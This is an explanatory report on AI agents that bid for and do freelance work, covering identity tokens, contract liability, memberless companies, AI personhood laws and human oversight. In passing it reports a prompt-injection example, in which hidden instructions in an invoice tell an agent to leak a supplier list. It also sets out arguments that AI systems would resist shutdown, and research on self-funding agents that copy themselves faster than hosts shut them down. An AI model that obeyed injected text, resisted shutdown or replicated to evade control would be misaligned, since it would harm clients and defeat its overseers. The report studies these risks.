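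When the agent tries to bid, the platform first verifies the ID token and agent-ID token with the provider. The delegation token refers to those two tokens by hashes, short codes calculated from their contents, so the platform recalculates the hashes and checks that they match. It then verifies the freelancer's signature, checks the expiry date and the revocation page, and decides whether the rules allow the bid. If someone had raised the spending limit from $18 to $180, the signature would no longer match and the platform would refuse the bid.

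The platform's records should name both the agent and its operator. Many agents now use their operator's login, so the records show only the operator. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token that identifies the two separately, which leaves a clear record if there is a dispute. The platform could also use the token to tell the shop owner whether the agent or the operator wrote to her.

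To cancel the delegation, the freelancer adds the token to the revocation page. If the platform checks that page hourly, the agent could keep bidding for up to an hour, although the spending limit would still stop it at $18. Contract law, not the cancellation, determines what happens to jobs the agent has already accepted.

The same design partly addresses the two problems with the 100 reviews. If the agent-ID token names the model, changing the model changes the token and its hash. The old delegation then fails the check until the freelancer signs a new one, and the platform can mark the date on the agent's profile. But if the token contains only the agent's name, or the operator doesn't update it, the platform won't detect the change.

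A thousand copies of an agent using one delegation token would share a single limit of $18 on any one platform. Two platforms that did not compare totals would each allow $18, so the freelancer would need a separate token for each platform.

The rules work best for things a computer can list, such as folders, websites and amounts of money. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too imprecise to enforce on their own. For example, no platform could check whether an agent followed a sensible instruction like "Only bid for jobs you can do well".

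### "Know your agent" and the work on standards

Some businesses call these checks "know your agent", after the banks' "know your customer". *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names several organisations that are developing them: GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers; the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords; and iProov, a face-verification company. Their backgrounds suggest that GLEIF would start with the company behind an agent, the FIDO Alliance with the login it uses, and iProov with the person who approves its actions.

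The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should change with each task, how to issue and cancel keys, and how to link an agent to a human. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It now plans a project to demonstrate solutions, but the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and had no project description.

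When this guidance arrives, it may not help labour platforms much at first. Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. An agent that a stranger connects to Upwork comes from an untrusted outside source, and the project leaves such agents for possible later work.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains why outside agents are harder to identify. A business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, particularly if she has given it her password. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to give agents their own logins tied to a user's, but NIST says this work is still at an early stage. It adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

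Standards bodies are also debating a version of the question about the 100 reviews. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. The distinction mattered less when most software did what its developer had programmed. Now an agent can create a second agent to do part of a job, and it is unclear how much the platform should know about the second one.

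Governments have the same difficulty with their own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Privacy, exclusion and control

Credentials that make agents traceable can make their operators traceable too. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show only that she had visited some airline sites, whereas the agent's instructions include details of her health, budget and plans. If the agent used one identifier everywhere, different companies could combine these details.

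Part of the remedy is to reveal less. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. South and colleagues suggest credentials that let users show only the necessary facts, and separate credentials for work and private life. The gain would be smaller on a labour platform, because the platform needs the freelancer's name to pay her. She could still keep her name from clients and other platforms.

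This privacy has a drawback for honest workers. If nobody can connect a freelancer's accounts on two platforms, she cannot easily take her 100 good reviews from one to the other. She would need a way to prove, when she chose to, that both accounts were hers, and a client would have to wonder about any accounts she had not mentioned.

Credentials could also shut out people who already struggle with document checks. A refugee without a passport might be unable to get a credential, and then her agent could not work. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that accept different evidence, such as government IDs, biometrics or a person's social connections. It would also help to follow Chan and colleagues' advice and keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits. But if most clients came to prefer agents with credentials, agents would in practice need one to find work.

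Having several issuers also reduces the power of each. If one login company confirmed the identity of every agent's operator, a mistaken suspension could stop a freelancer's agents on all her platforms at once. South and colleagues' main design depends on such a provider. They also discuss an alternative in which operators carry signed credentials that a platform can verify without always relying on a single provider, though these take extra work to renew and cancel.

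However, having more issuers weakens the limit on new names. If a platform accepted personhood credentials from five issuers, one person might obtain five and open five accounts. That is still far fewer than a thousand, so most platforms would probably accept the weaker limit.

### Stolen keys and bad work

A thief who obtains an agent's credentials may be able to act as the agent, because many access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and that agents carry them across many networks and tools. The freelancer's agent might handle files from dozens of strangers in a week, which gives a thief many chances to steal its credentials.

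NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, cover only a few actions and work with only one service. It also recommends proof of possession, where the agent must show that it holds a secret key that is never sent with the token. Someone who copied the token from a log could not use it without the key. Someone who took over the computer might get both the token and the key, and could use them until the token expired or the freelancer noticed. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens in September, so a platform does not have to wait for standards written for agents.

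An agent can have all of this and still do its job badly. A valid delegation token shows that the freelancer allowed the agent to bid for spreadsheet work, but not that the addresses are correct, that the agent read the brief, or that she would have approved of how it behaved.

An agent can also do harm while its credentials are valid. One of the shop owner's invoices might contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to send the supplier list to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. An agent that followed them would still pass every identity check. If the delegation allowed the agent to send files only through the platform, and software outside the agent enforced that rule, the agent could not send the list to that address. The rule would not stop the agent from following hidden instructions to change a few addresses in the spreadsheet.

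Clients therefore need evidence about the work in addition to the credential. When an agent's model changes, a platform could hide the agent's old reviews until it has done a few test jobs with known answers. The platform could also check a sample of deliveries without telling the operator which ones. Either measure would cost money, and the platform would have to decide whether to charge the operator, the client or both.

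## Who is bound by the contract and who owns the earnings

Suppose the shop owner next wants a small program that reads each new invoice and adds the supplier's address to her spreadsheet. She posts the job for $500 on a board where agents can register themselves, and an agent accepts it. She tries the program on three invoices and approves it, and the board pays out $450 after a 10% fee. A month later, she finds the program has skipped every supplier with an accent in its name.

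The customer who wants her money back cannot sue the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. Current US law generally holds the operator responsible instead. The operator made the promise, owes any refund, owns the $450 and owes tax on it. Cases are harder when nobody can find the operator, or when the operator denies that the agent was acting on their behalf.

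### How software can make a binding promise

The main rules are older than modern AI. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without an individual reviewing each step. One of the drafters' examples was a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer.

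Under section 14 of the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or read the terms. A program can also form one with a person, as the agent did with the shop owner. The operator therefore cannot avoid the contract by saying that no human on her side intended it. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

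The agent does not become a party to the contract. Section 9 attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment treats an electronic agent's actions as those of whoever uses it. The drafters called the program a tool with "no independent volition of its own". That description fits a computer that reorders parts better than an agent that chooses which jobs to bid for. But the drafters also wrote that software might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for this.

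Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably make binding transactions for their users. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also allows this, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) interprets this condition as letting courts decide when an agent's act counts as its user's. Disputes are therefore more likely to be about whom the agent was acting for than about whether software can make a contract.

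The question of who is bound by a contract matters most on boards where agents accept jobs themselves. Under the terms of Upwork's test programme, a person has to log in to make a contract binding, and users are responsible for everything their connected agents do.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are fundamentally software and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to manage them. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot give the consent that an agency relationship requires.

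The difference between human and AI agents matters when an agent goes further than its user wanted. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, because it was reasonable to believe the boss would agree, so the boss has to cover the cost. An assistant who chartered a plane might have to pay for it personally. A human agent therefore bears some of the risk of overstepping, but an AI agent can't because it has no money to lose.

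Suppose the operator had told her agent to accept nothing over $300, and it took the $500 job anyway. If a human assistant had done this, the shop owner might still be able to hold the boss to the contract under a rule called apparent authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that the rule applies when an outsider reasonably believes the assistant has authority. Baker McKenzie adds that the belief must come from the boss's own words or conduct.

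The uniform act probably leads to the same result for software, because the operator chose the tool and put it to work. A secret $300 limit would not help her much. She would have a better argument if a signed delegation had stated the limit and the board or the shop owner could have checked it before the agent accepted. Baker McKenzie expects such disputes to turn partly on which permissions and credentials the agent received and how its authority appeared to others.

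Desai and Riedl would rather prevent the problem with software than rely on penalties designed for people. If the board's systems rejected any contract above the operator's limit, nobody would have to argue later about the agent's authority.

### The refund, the code and the tax

The uniform act leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary contract law. If the operator's agent promised a program that would read all the shop owner's invoices, delivering one that skips some breaks that promise, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The shop owner would not normally have to prove that the operator was careless. Her approval of the work might count against her, depending on the board's terms and how easily she could have noticed the fault.

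A larger loss is harder to recover. Suppose the program also deleted her order records, which cost $5,000 to rebuild. A claim for negligence may depend on whether the operator should have foreseen the damage, and an agent with a broad goal can do things its operator never reviewed or expected. According to Baker McKenzie, a California law passed in 2025 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the other side was partly at fault.

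The uniform act has a rule for people who make a mistake while dealing with software. If the shop owner had typed $5,000 instead of $500 and the agent had accepted without giving her a chance to correct it, she could cancel, provided she reported the mistake promptly, returned what she had received and had not benefited from it. The rule does not protect an operator whose agent bids $50 instead of $500. The operator would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on whatever the contract says about errors.

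The $450 belongs to the operator because the agent cannot own anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes today's AI systems as property without legal rights or duties. If the operator used a company account, the money belongs to the company. If she rented an account from someone else, the platform pays the account holder, and she may have trouble enforcing a private deal that the platform's terms forbid.

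US copyright generally requires a human author, and Baker McKenzie warns that code an agent writes independently from high-level prompts may have no protection. The operator would then have no copyright to pass on to the shop owner, who could still use the program but might be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. This hardly matters for a $500 invoice reader, but it could matter a great deal to a company that plans to sell the software.

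The operator receives the money and the agent has no taxpayer number, so the operator has to declare the income for tax, whether or not the platform reports the payment. If she leaves the money in a wallet for the agent to spend on computing, it probably still counts as her income, though she may be able to deduct the computing as a business expense.

Running the agent on a server abroad would probably not move the income there for tax purposes. The uniform act normally treats an electronic message as sent from the sender's place of business, and the drafters thought the same rule should apply when tax depends on where a message was sent from. But their comment is guidance on electronic records, and tax authorities have their own rules.

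### When the operator is missing, abroad or denies it

If the job board pays in cryptocurrency and doesn't check identities, the shop owner may know only a wallet address. Her contract is still with whoever used the agent. She can use any kind of evidence, including digital keys, to prove who that was, but a key shows only that someone who held it signed the contract. Unless a record links the key to a name, she won't know whom to sue, even though her claim is valid.

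Finding the operator's name may not help if the operator lives abroad. Suing in another country over $500 would almost certainly cost more than it recovered, so the shop owner would depend on the board's dispute process or a chargeback. Clients of human freelancers overseas have the same problem, but an agent can take on many more jobs at once. An operator who sold faulty code to 100 clients at $500 each could collect $50,000 before fees, and no single client would have lost enough to justify suing.

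The operator might instead say that the agent was not acting for her. If a thief used her key, she can present evidence of forgery. According to the drafters' comments on the uniform act, a business might need to rely on its security procedures to rebut a claim that a hacker intervened, and stronger procedures make better evidence. If hidden instructions in a client's file led her own agent to accept the job, her position is weaker, because she set the agent to work. The holder of a rented account might say she knew nothing about the job. The platform could still enforce its terms against her, but the shop owner might have to persuade a court that the holder was a party to the contract.

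Few US court decisions deal explicitly with AI agents. Baker McKenzie describes one of the first, in which an AI agent used customers' accounts on a large online marketplace and disguised its activity as ordinary browsing. The marketplace sued the developer, and the district court ordered a temporary halt. The court did not accept, at that stage, that an agent automatically has its user's permission to enter a site. The order is on hold during an appeal. If other courts agree with the district court, an operator could owe a client the work her agent promised while also facing a claim from the platform for sending the agent there.

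### When the agent is the client

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for errands, raises the question of who the worker's contract is with. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney, lists the agent's developer, the platform and the company that owns the account as possible parties. It argues that no contract law was written for this arrangement.

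The gap is smaller than that, at least in the United States, because the uniform act covers contracts between an individual and an electronic agent and attributes the agent's acts to the person using it. The worker's practical problem is identifying that person. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow, so a worker who finishes a task has less need of the operator's name than one who is injured or loses money before finishing.

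Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a job he took putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a taxi, then told him the flyers were not ready. Escrow does not cover a wasted taxi fare. Every task he found was advertising for an AI startup, so each job probably had a company behind it that he could have billed, if he could identify it.

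The JURIST commentary also describes a more dangerous possibility, in which someone tells an agent to learn a person's daily routine and the agent splits the job among strangers. One would confirm when the target leaves a building each morning, and another would note which car is parked outside a different address at night. Each errand would seem harmless to the worker doing it. The victim would need to find the agent's operator, who is probably the only person who knows what the errands were for.

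### A company with no members

If an agent could act through a company that no person owned or controlled, the company could be the party to the contract. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986 a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owner.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to put a program in charge of a limited liability company (LLC) under existing US law. An LLC is a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. Bayern's later summary, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), explains the steps. A person forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement that gives legal effect to the program's decisions and says the company will continue without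 members. The person then withdraws, leaving the program in charge.

A model law that more than 20 states base their rules on normally requires an LLC to dissolve after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change that default. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. In another version of the idea, the founder avoids having a memberless company by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both.

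If the plan worked, the contract would bind the company to deliver the shop owner's program. The company would own the $450, owe the tax and be the defendant if she sued. She might be no better off, because the company could have spent the money on computing and have nothing left. An ordinary LLC can run out of money too, but she could at least look for an owner who had misused the LLC.

Bayern expects lawyers to object that courts would reject such an absurd result, but says it is unclear who could challenge it or on what grounds. If a robot-run LLC bought a house at a fair price, the seller would have little reason to demand it back. Courts would also struggle to distinguish this LLC from one whose single human member had promised by contract never to interfere. Bayern adds that states usually respect the rules of the state where a company was formed, so one permissive state could be enough.

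In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that software can control a company in this way and considers it a serious danger. Prison does not deter software, so LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people run. A legal identity would help the software trade with people and hide that it is software. States compete to attract companies, which discourages strict rules, and a company can leave a state that imposes them. LoPucki examined eight foreign jurisdictions, and all but China and Japan gave companies at least one way to move in and out.

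LoPucki argues in part that governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register. The US federal government no longer requires American companies to report their owners, and this includes memberless companies formed in a US state. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

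Banks are a more effective obstacle because they must still identify an individual who controls the company when it opens its first account. Neither a program nor a second LLC would qualify. The founder could stay on as manager, but then the bank would have her name. She could also pay someone to pose as the manager, and the bank might not notice that this person only followed the program's instructions.

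A memberless company that dealt only in cryptocurrency might never need a bank, which is why Bayern's original essay began with Bitcoin. Such a company could work through job boards that pay in stablecoins, but those boards have paid out very little so far.

### The case for giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose letting some future AI systems make contracts, own property and sue in their own names rather than through a company. The proposal covers systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and pursue their own goals. It is meant to prevent a violent conflict between these systems and humans.

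Their argument uses game theory. Under present law, a company that owns an AI system with unwanted goals has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it. The system has good reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. Each side therefore does best by striking first, even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening the system with punishment adds little deterrence, since it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch it off is hard to believe, because people might go back on it as the technology improves.

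Salib and Goldstein argue that trade changes these incentives. If an AI system could sell its work for computing power and enforce the deal in court, both sides would gain from each trade and would lose future gains if they fought. They compare AI systems to corporations, which already have these rights without being human. They also think AI systems must have these rights before the law can impose duties on them. For example, an agent that owned its $450 could owe the shop owner a refund.

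The case against legal personhood is strong for the agents on today's job boards. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) is sympathetic to keeping the option open, but warns that legal status for AI could weaken human accountability and help a rogue system accumulate wealth. For example, an operator could charge her agent $450 for computing after every $450 job. If a client were then owed a refund, the agent would owe it but have no money, and the operator would keep the $450. People already use companies with few assets this way, and agents are much easier to create.

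The law would also need a way to determine which agent owned what. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses how to tell one AI from another. If the operator made a thousand copies of the agent after it delivered the faulty program, a court would need to know which of them owed the shop owner her money.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and four states had enacted them by September 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises the bills as premature, gives the position in several other states. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) records the votes in Tennessee.

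| State | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 | AI Frontiers |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | AI Frontiers |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 | AI Frontiers |
| Tennessee | Enacted in 2026, after votes of 26–6 and 93–2 | AI Frontiers, AI Law Wiki |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, but not law by September | The Regulatory Review, AI Frontiers |
| Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Introduced, but not law by September 2026 | The Regulatory Review, AI Frontiers |
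| Wisconsin | Introduced, but not law by September 2026 | AI Frontiers |

Some sponsors have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Others are responding to public concern about AI's place in society. AI Frontiers expects the laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems already have no rights or duties of their own. The laws mainly stop a state's judges from recognising an AI system as a person in a future case.

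The Ohio bill would go further. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that it would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, and would place liability on users. For the shop owner's faulty program, this would mostly write the current answer into statute. It could also prevent companies formed in Ohio from using Bayern's plan. AI Frontiers notes that the laws already in force do not address whether software can run a company, so someone could still try the plan elsewhere. The resulting company could probably do business in Ohio.

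## Whether identity checks keep a human in charge

US law generally holds an operator responsible for her agent's promises, and banks and most large platforms verify her identity, but neither the law nor these checks require her to monitor the agent's work. The freelancer who won the shop owner's $200 spreadsheet job would have passed the same identity check whether she read every line her agent wrote or none of it.

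### Who makes each decision in a job

A paid job involves at least six decisions: which job to apply for, what to bid, whether to sign, when the work is ready to deliver, when to collect the money and what to spend it on. The table shows who would make each one for the spreadsheet job under four arrangements. "Free use" means the operator has handed over her login, so the agent can do anything she could. On Upwork, this would break the test programme's rule that users must take binding actions themselves.

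| Decision | AI as a tool | Agent with confirmations | Agent with free use of its operator's account | Agent that pays for its own computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing work | Freelancer | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Bidding | Freelancer | Agent drafts, freelancer confirms | Agent | Agent |
| Signing | Freelancer | Freelancer | Agent | Agent |
| Delivering | Freelancer | Agent prepares, freelancer probably confirms | Agent | Agent |
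| Receiving money | Freelancer | Freelancer | Agent, into the operator's bank account | Agent, into a wallet it controls |
| Spending money | Freelancer | Freelancer | Operator, apart from what the agent spends on bids | Agent |

The identity check usually happens before any of the six decisions, and it does not record who makes them. An operator who gives her agent free use of her account may decide only how to spend the money, but she passes the same check as a freelancer who does everything herself. The check matters mainly when an agent tries to collect money of its own, because no bank will open an account for it.

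A person's control also depends on which decisions she keeps. If the agent bids for an unsuitable job, the operator loses $1.80, but if it signs a contract she cannot fulfil or sends a client's invoices to the wrong person, she may be unable to undo the damage. A freelancer who personally signs every contract and checks every delivery therefore has more control than one who confirms 100 messages a day without reading them.

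### The argument that the checks act as a brake

The argument for relying on identity checks is that an agent needs an account to earn fiat money, and an account needs an identified person behind it, so a person can always stop the payments.

One attraction of relying on identity checks is that they don't require the agent to be well behaved, or anyone to understand how its model works. A more capable model still lacks the personal details the checks ask for, such as a date of birth. Banks in most of the world already run these checks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that could keep themselves running without people, treats accounts that require an identity as a choke point. An agent with plenty of money might still stop working if it lost such an account.

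The claim about fiat money holds for most paid work, but an agent can avoid fiat money by earning stablecoins and spending them directly on computing. Qu and colleagues point out that OpenRouter, a service that sells access to AI models, already accepts cryptocurrency.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call an economy of agents "permeable" if events inside it can easily affect the human economy, and vice versa. They add that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. Identity checks at banks and exchanges make it harder for money to cross between the two economies. They do much less to stop work from crossing, since an agent paid in stablecoins can still deliver a faulty program to a real shop.

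An account needs a person to open it, but that person may since have rented it to a stranger. Even an honest account holder may not be monitoring the account, because an operator who schedules automatic withdrawals can satisfy the identity checks for months without logging in again.

Freezing the payment also comes too late to prevent harm done during the job. On Upwork, a fixed payment becomes available only days after the freelancer submits the work. Suppose the agent sent the shop owner's supplier list to a stranger while building her spreadsheet. Freezing the payout would cost the operator $180, but the stranger would still have the list.

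Cutting off an agent's earnings does not necessarily stop the agent. If the operator pays for its computing with her own card, it can keep working without income. She could stop it faster by shutting down the program or cancelling the account that buys the computing. Losing its earnings would stop only an agent that depends on them, and such an agent is also the most likely to keep its money in a wallet that no bank can freeze.

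Identity checks are still useful in a more limited way. They give platforms, banks and courts an account to freeze, and they give the operator a reason to supervise her agent. The strength of that reason depends on what she could lose. An operator with 500 jobs a month might treat a few refunds as an ordinary expense.

### How carefully people confirm what agents do

Confirmation steps are supposed to make sure the person behind the account is paying attention. Nobody has published figures on how carefully freelancers check their agents' bids. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, which used to ask users to approve each action by default.

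Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

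Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught six that the check missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a freelancer whose account is at risk. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it benefits if customers let its agents work longer. Even so, the gap is large enough that confirmations alone look like a poor safeguard, especially when there are many.

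Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

People seem to pay more attention when a request covers more than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. A contract or a finished spreadsheet is more like a plan than a single command, because a freelancer can read it and judge whether it makes sense. A platform would probably get better supervision by asking her to review the contract and the finished spreadsheet properly than by making her confirm every message.

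Experienced users do not simply stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

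Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The agent also contributes to oversight by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

The same study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes marked them as involving a person when they didn't. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

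Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its experiment with dangerous commands supports that view. But nearly half of the actions it studied were in software engineering, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works. An operator who sells Polish translations but cannot read Polish can't check the work that way, and watching her agent do it would not help her much.

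*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not enough if that person is "only a symbolic approver without time, competence or authority". Such a person could still pass an identity check. A freelancer who approves 120 bids an hour lacks time, and the operator who cannot read Polish lacks competence. Someone a company pays to pose as its manager may have neither the knowledge to question the software nor any real authority to overrule it.

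Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to decide so quickly that people often won't be able to supervise them in real time. They propose several layers of oversight. Automated systems would watch for fraud and other problems, and a second set could put temporary holds on accounts or transactions while collecting evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, unusual or serious cases. On a labour platform, a hold could stop an agent from taking new jobs before its operator noticed anything wrong. The identity check would help the platform find the operator and stop her from opening another account.

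### Agents that pay for themselves

The brake would be weakest for an agent that earned enough to run without anyone's support. Qu and colleagues give the condition for this. With the platform's fee taken out of the earnings, it is:

Expected earnings after fees ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers and storage + transactions + failed attempts

Both sides of the condition cover the same period, such as a week. An agent that meets it no longer needs an operator to top up its funds, though an operator may still take the profit.

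How much an agent can earn depends heavily on where it works. If it succeeds 41.3% of the time, as Fable 5.2 did on the Remote Labor Index, and pays a 10% fee, a $200 job would bring in an average of $74 per attempt. A $6 job, the average on one of the agent job boards, would bring in $2.23. Upwork has the larger jobs but pays an identified person, while the boards that will pay an anonymous wallet have handled very little money.

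*79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a self-published account by samiopenlife, describes an agent project that fell far short of the condition. Its title gives $2,370 in spending and $50 in earnings. The agent spent much of its time writing articles and building a website where agents could comment on each other's work, and it acknowledges that "None of this earns money directly." The project therefore doesn't show how much a better-directed agent could earn.

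Covering its costs would not make an agent impossible to stop. The company that hosts it could still shut it down, however much money it had. Qu and colleagues therefore describe a further stage, in which the agent rents more servers and starts copies of itself. Its line of copies survives if:

Rate of starting new copies > rate at which others shut copies down

If hosting companies closed three copies of an agent a week and the agent started four, the number of copies would keep growing. In a final stage, the agents could also change their own methods and code when a platform found a way to block them.

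Qu and colleagues worry that such agents would drift towards whatever pays best, including fraud and spam, even if their developers had intended something harmless. They consider training agents to respect the law a partial safeguard. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same pressure in a hypothetical job market. An agent that solves problems cheaply can afford to make copies. One copy wins more work by bidding below the usual price, and its own copies do the same. Agents that run out of money disappear, so those that undercut people survive even if nobody designed them to do it.

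*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a more extreme result from an economic model by Ely and Szentes. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work properly. The fast-multiplying machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is highly simplified and does not predict what will happen on job boards. But the result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, which is a reason to want reliable identifiers for agents as well as for people.

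Others think self-funding agents will be harmless because they will be too unprofitable, too easy to shut down or too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues agree that the agents are too unprofitable for now, but argue that an agent only has to be profitable at one narrow kind of work. They argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents are, not whether they exist. They also point out that early botnets (networks of hijacked computers) seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

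They concede a lot in their reply about control. Ten million self-funding agents would affect freelancers far more than ten would, so measures that keep these agents rare would prevent most of the harm to wages. Keeping them rare would do less to prevent harm from crime, because a single agent that commits fraud and keeps copying itself could hurt many people.

The first self-funding agents will probably still have owners. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that give them a share of the agents' income, for example through a common wallet. A developer who can withdraw from that wallet can also cut off the agents' funds. But if nobody has checked the developer's identity, a client or court may not know whom to ask to do this.

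### Keep agents out, name their operators or let them earn

Governments and platforms can keep agents out of paid work, admit them under a named operator or let them earn independently. The choice matters to freelancers, many of whom are already losing work to AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that in Siddiq and Zhang's data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers, demand fell about 7% in the job categories most exposed to AI. Beginners seem to have lost more. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business article.

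The losses began long before agents could complete many jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* found that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the AI releases of 2022. Huxiu attributes the recent fall in small jobs mainly to clients doing the work themselves with tools such as ChatGPT. There is also some growth. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, though both companies benefit from that finding. A beginner who has lost a $100 translation job may not be able to do those projects.

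Keeping agents out makes the most sense when the client is paying for a human answer, as in surveys. On freelance markets, a ban could also protect beginners from competing with agents that work around the clock and can copy themselves. Hadfield and Koh ask whether some agents might be too dangerous to allow into markets at all, given how poorly people can monitor them.

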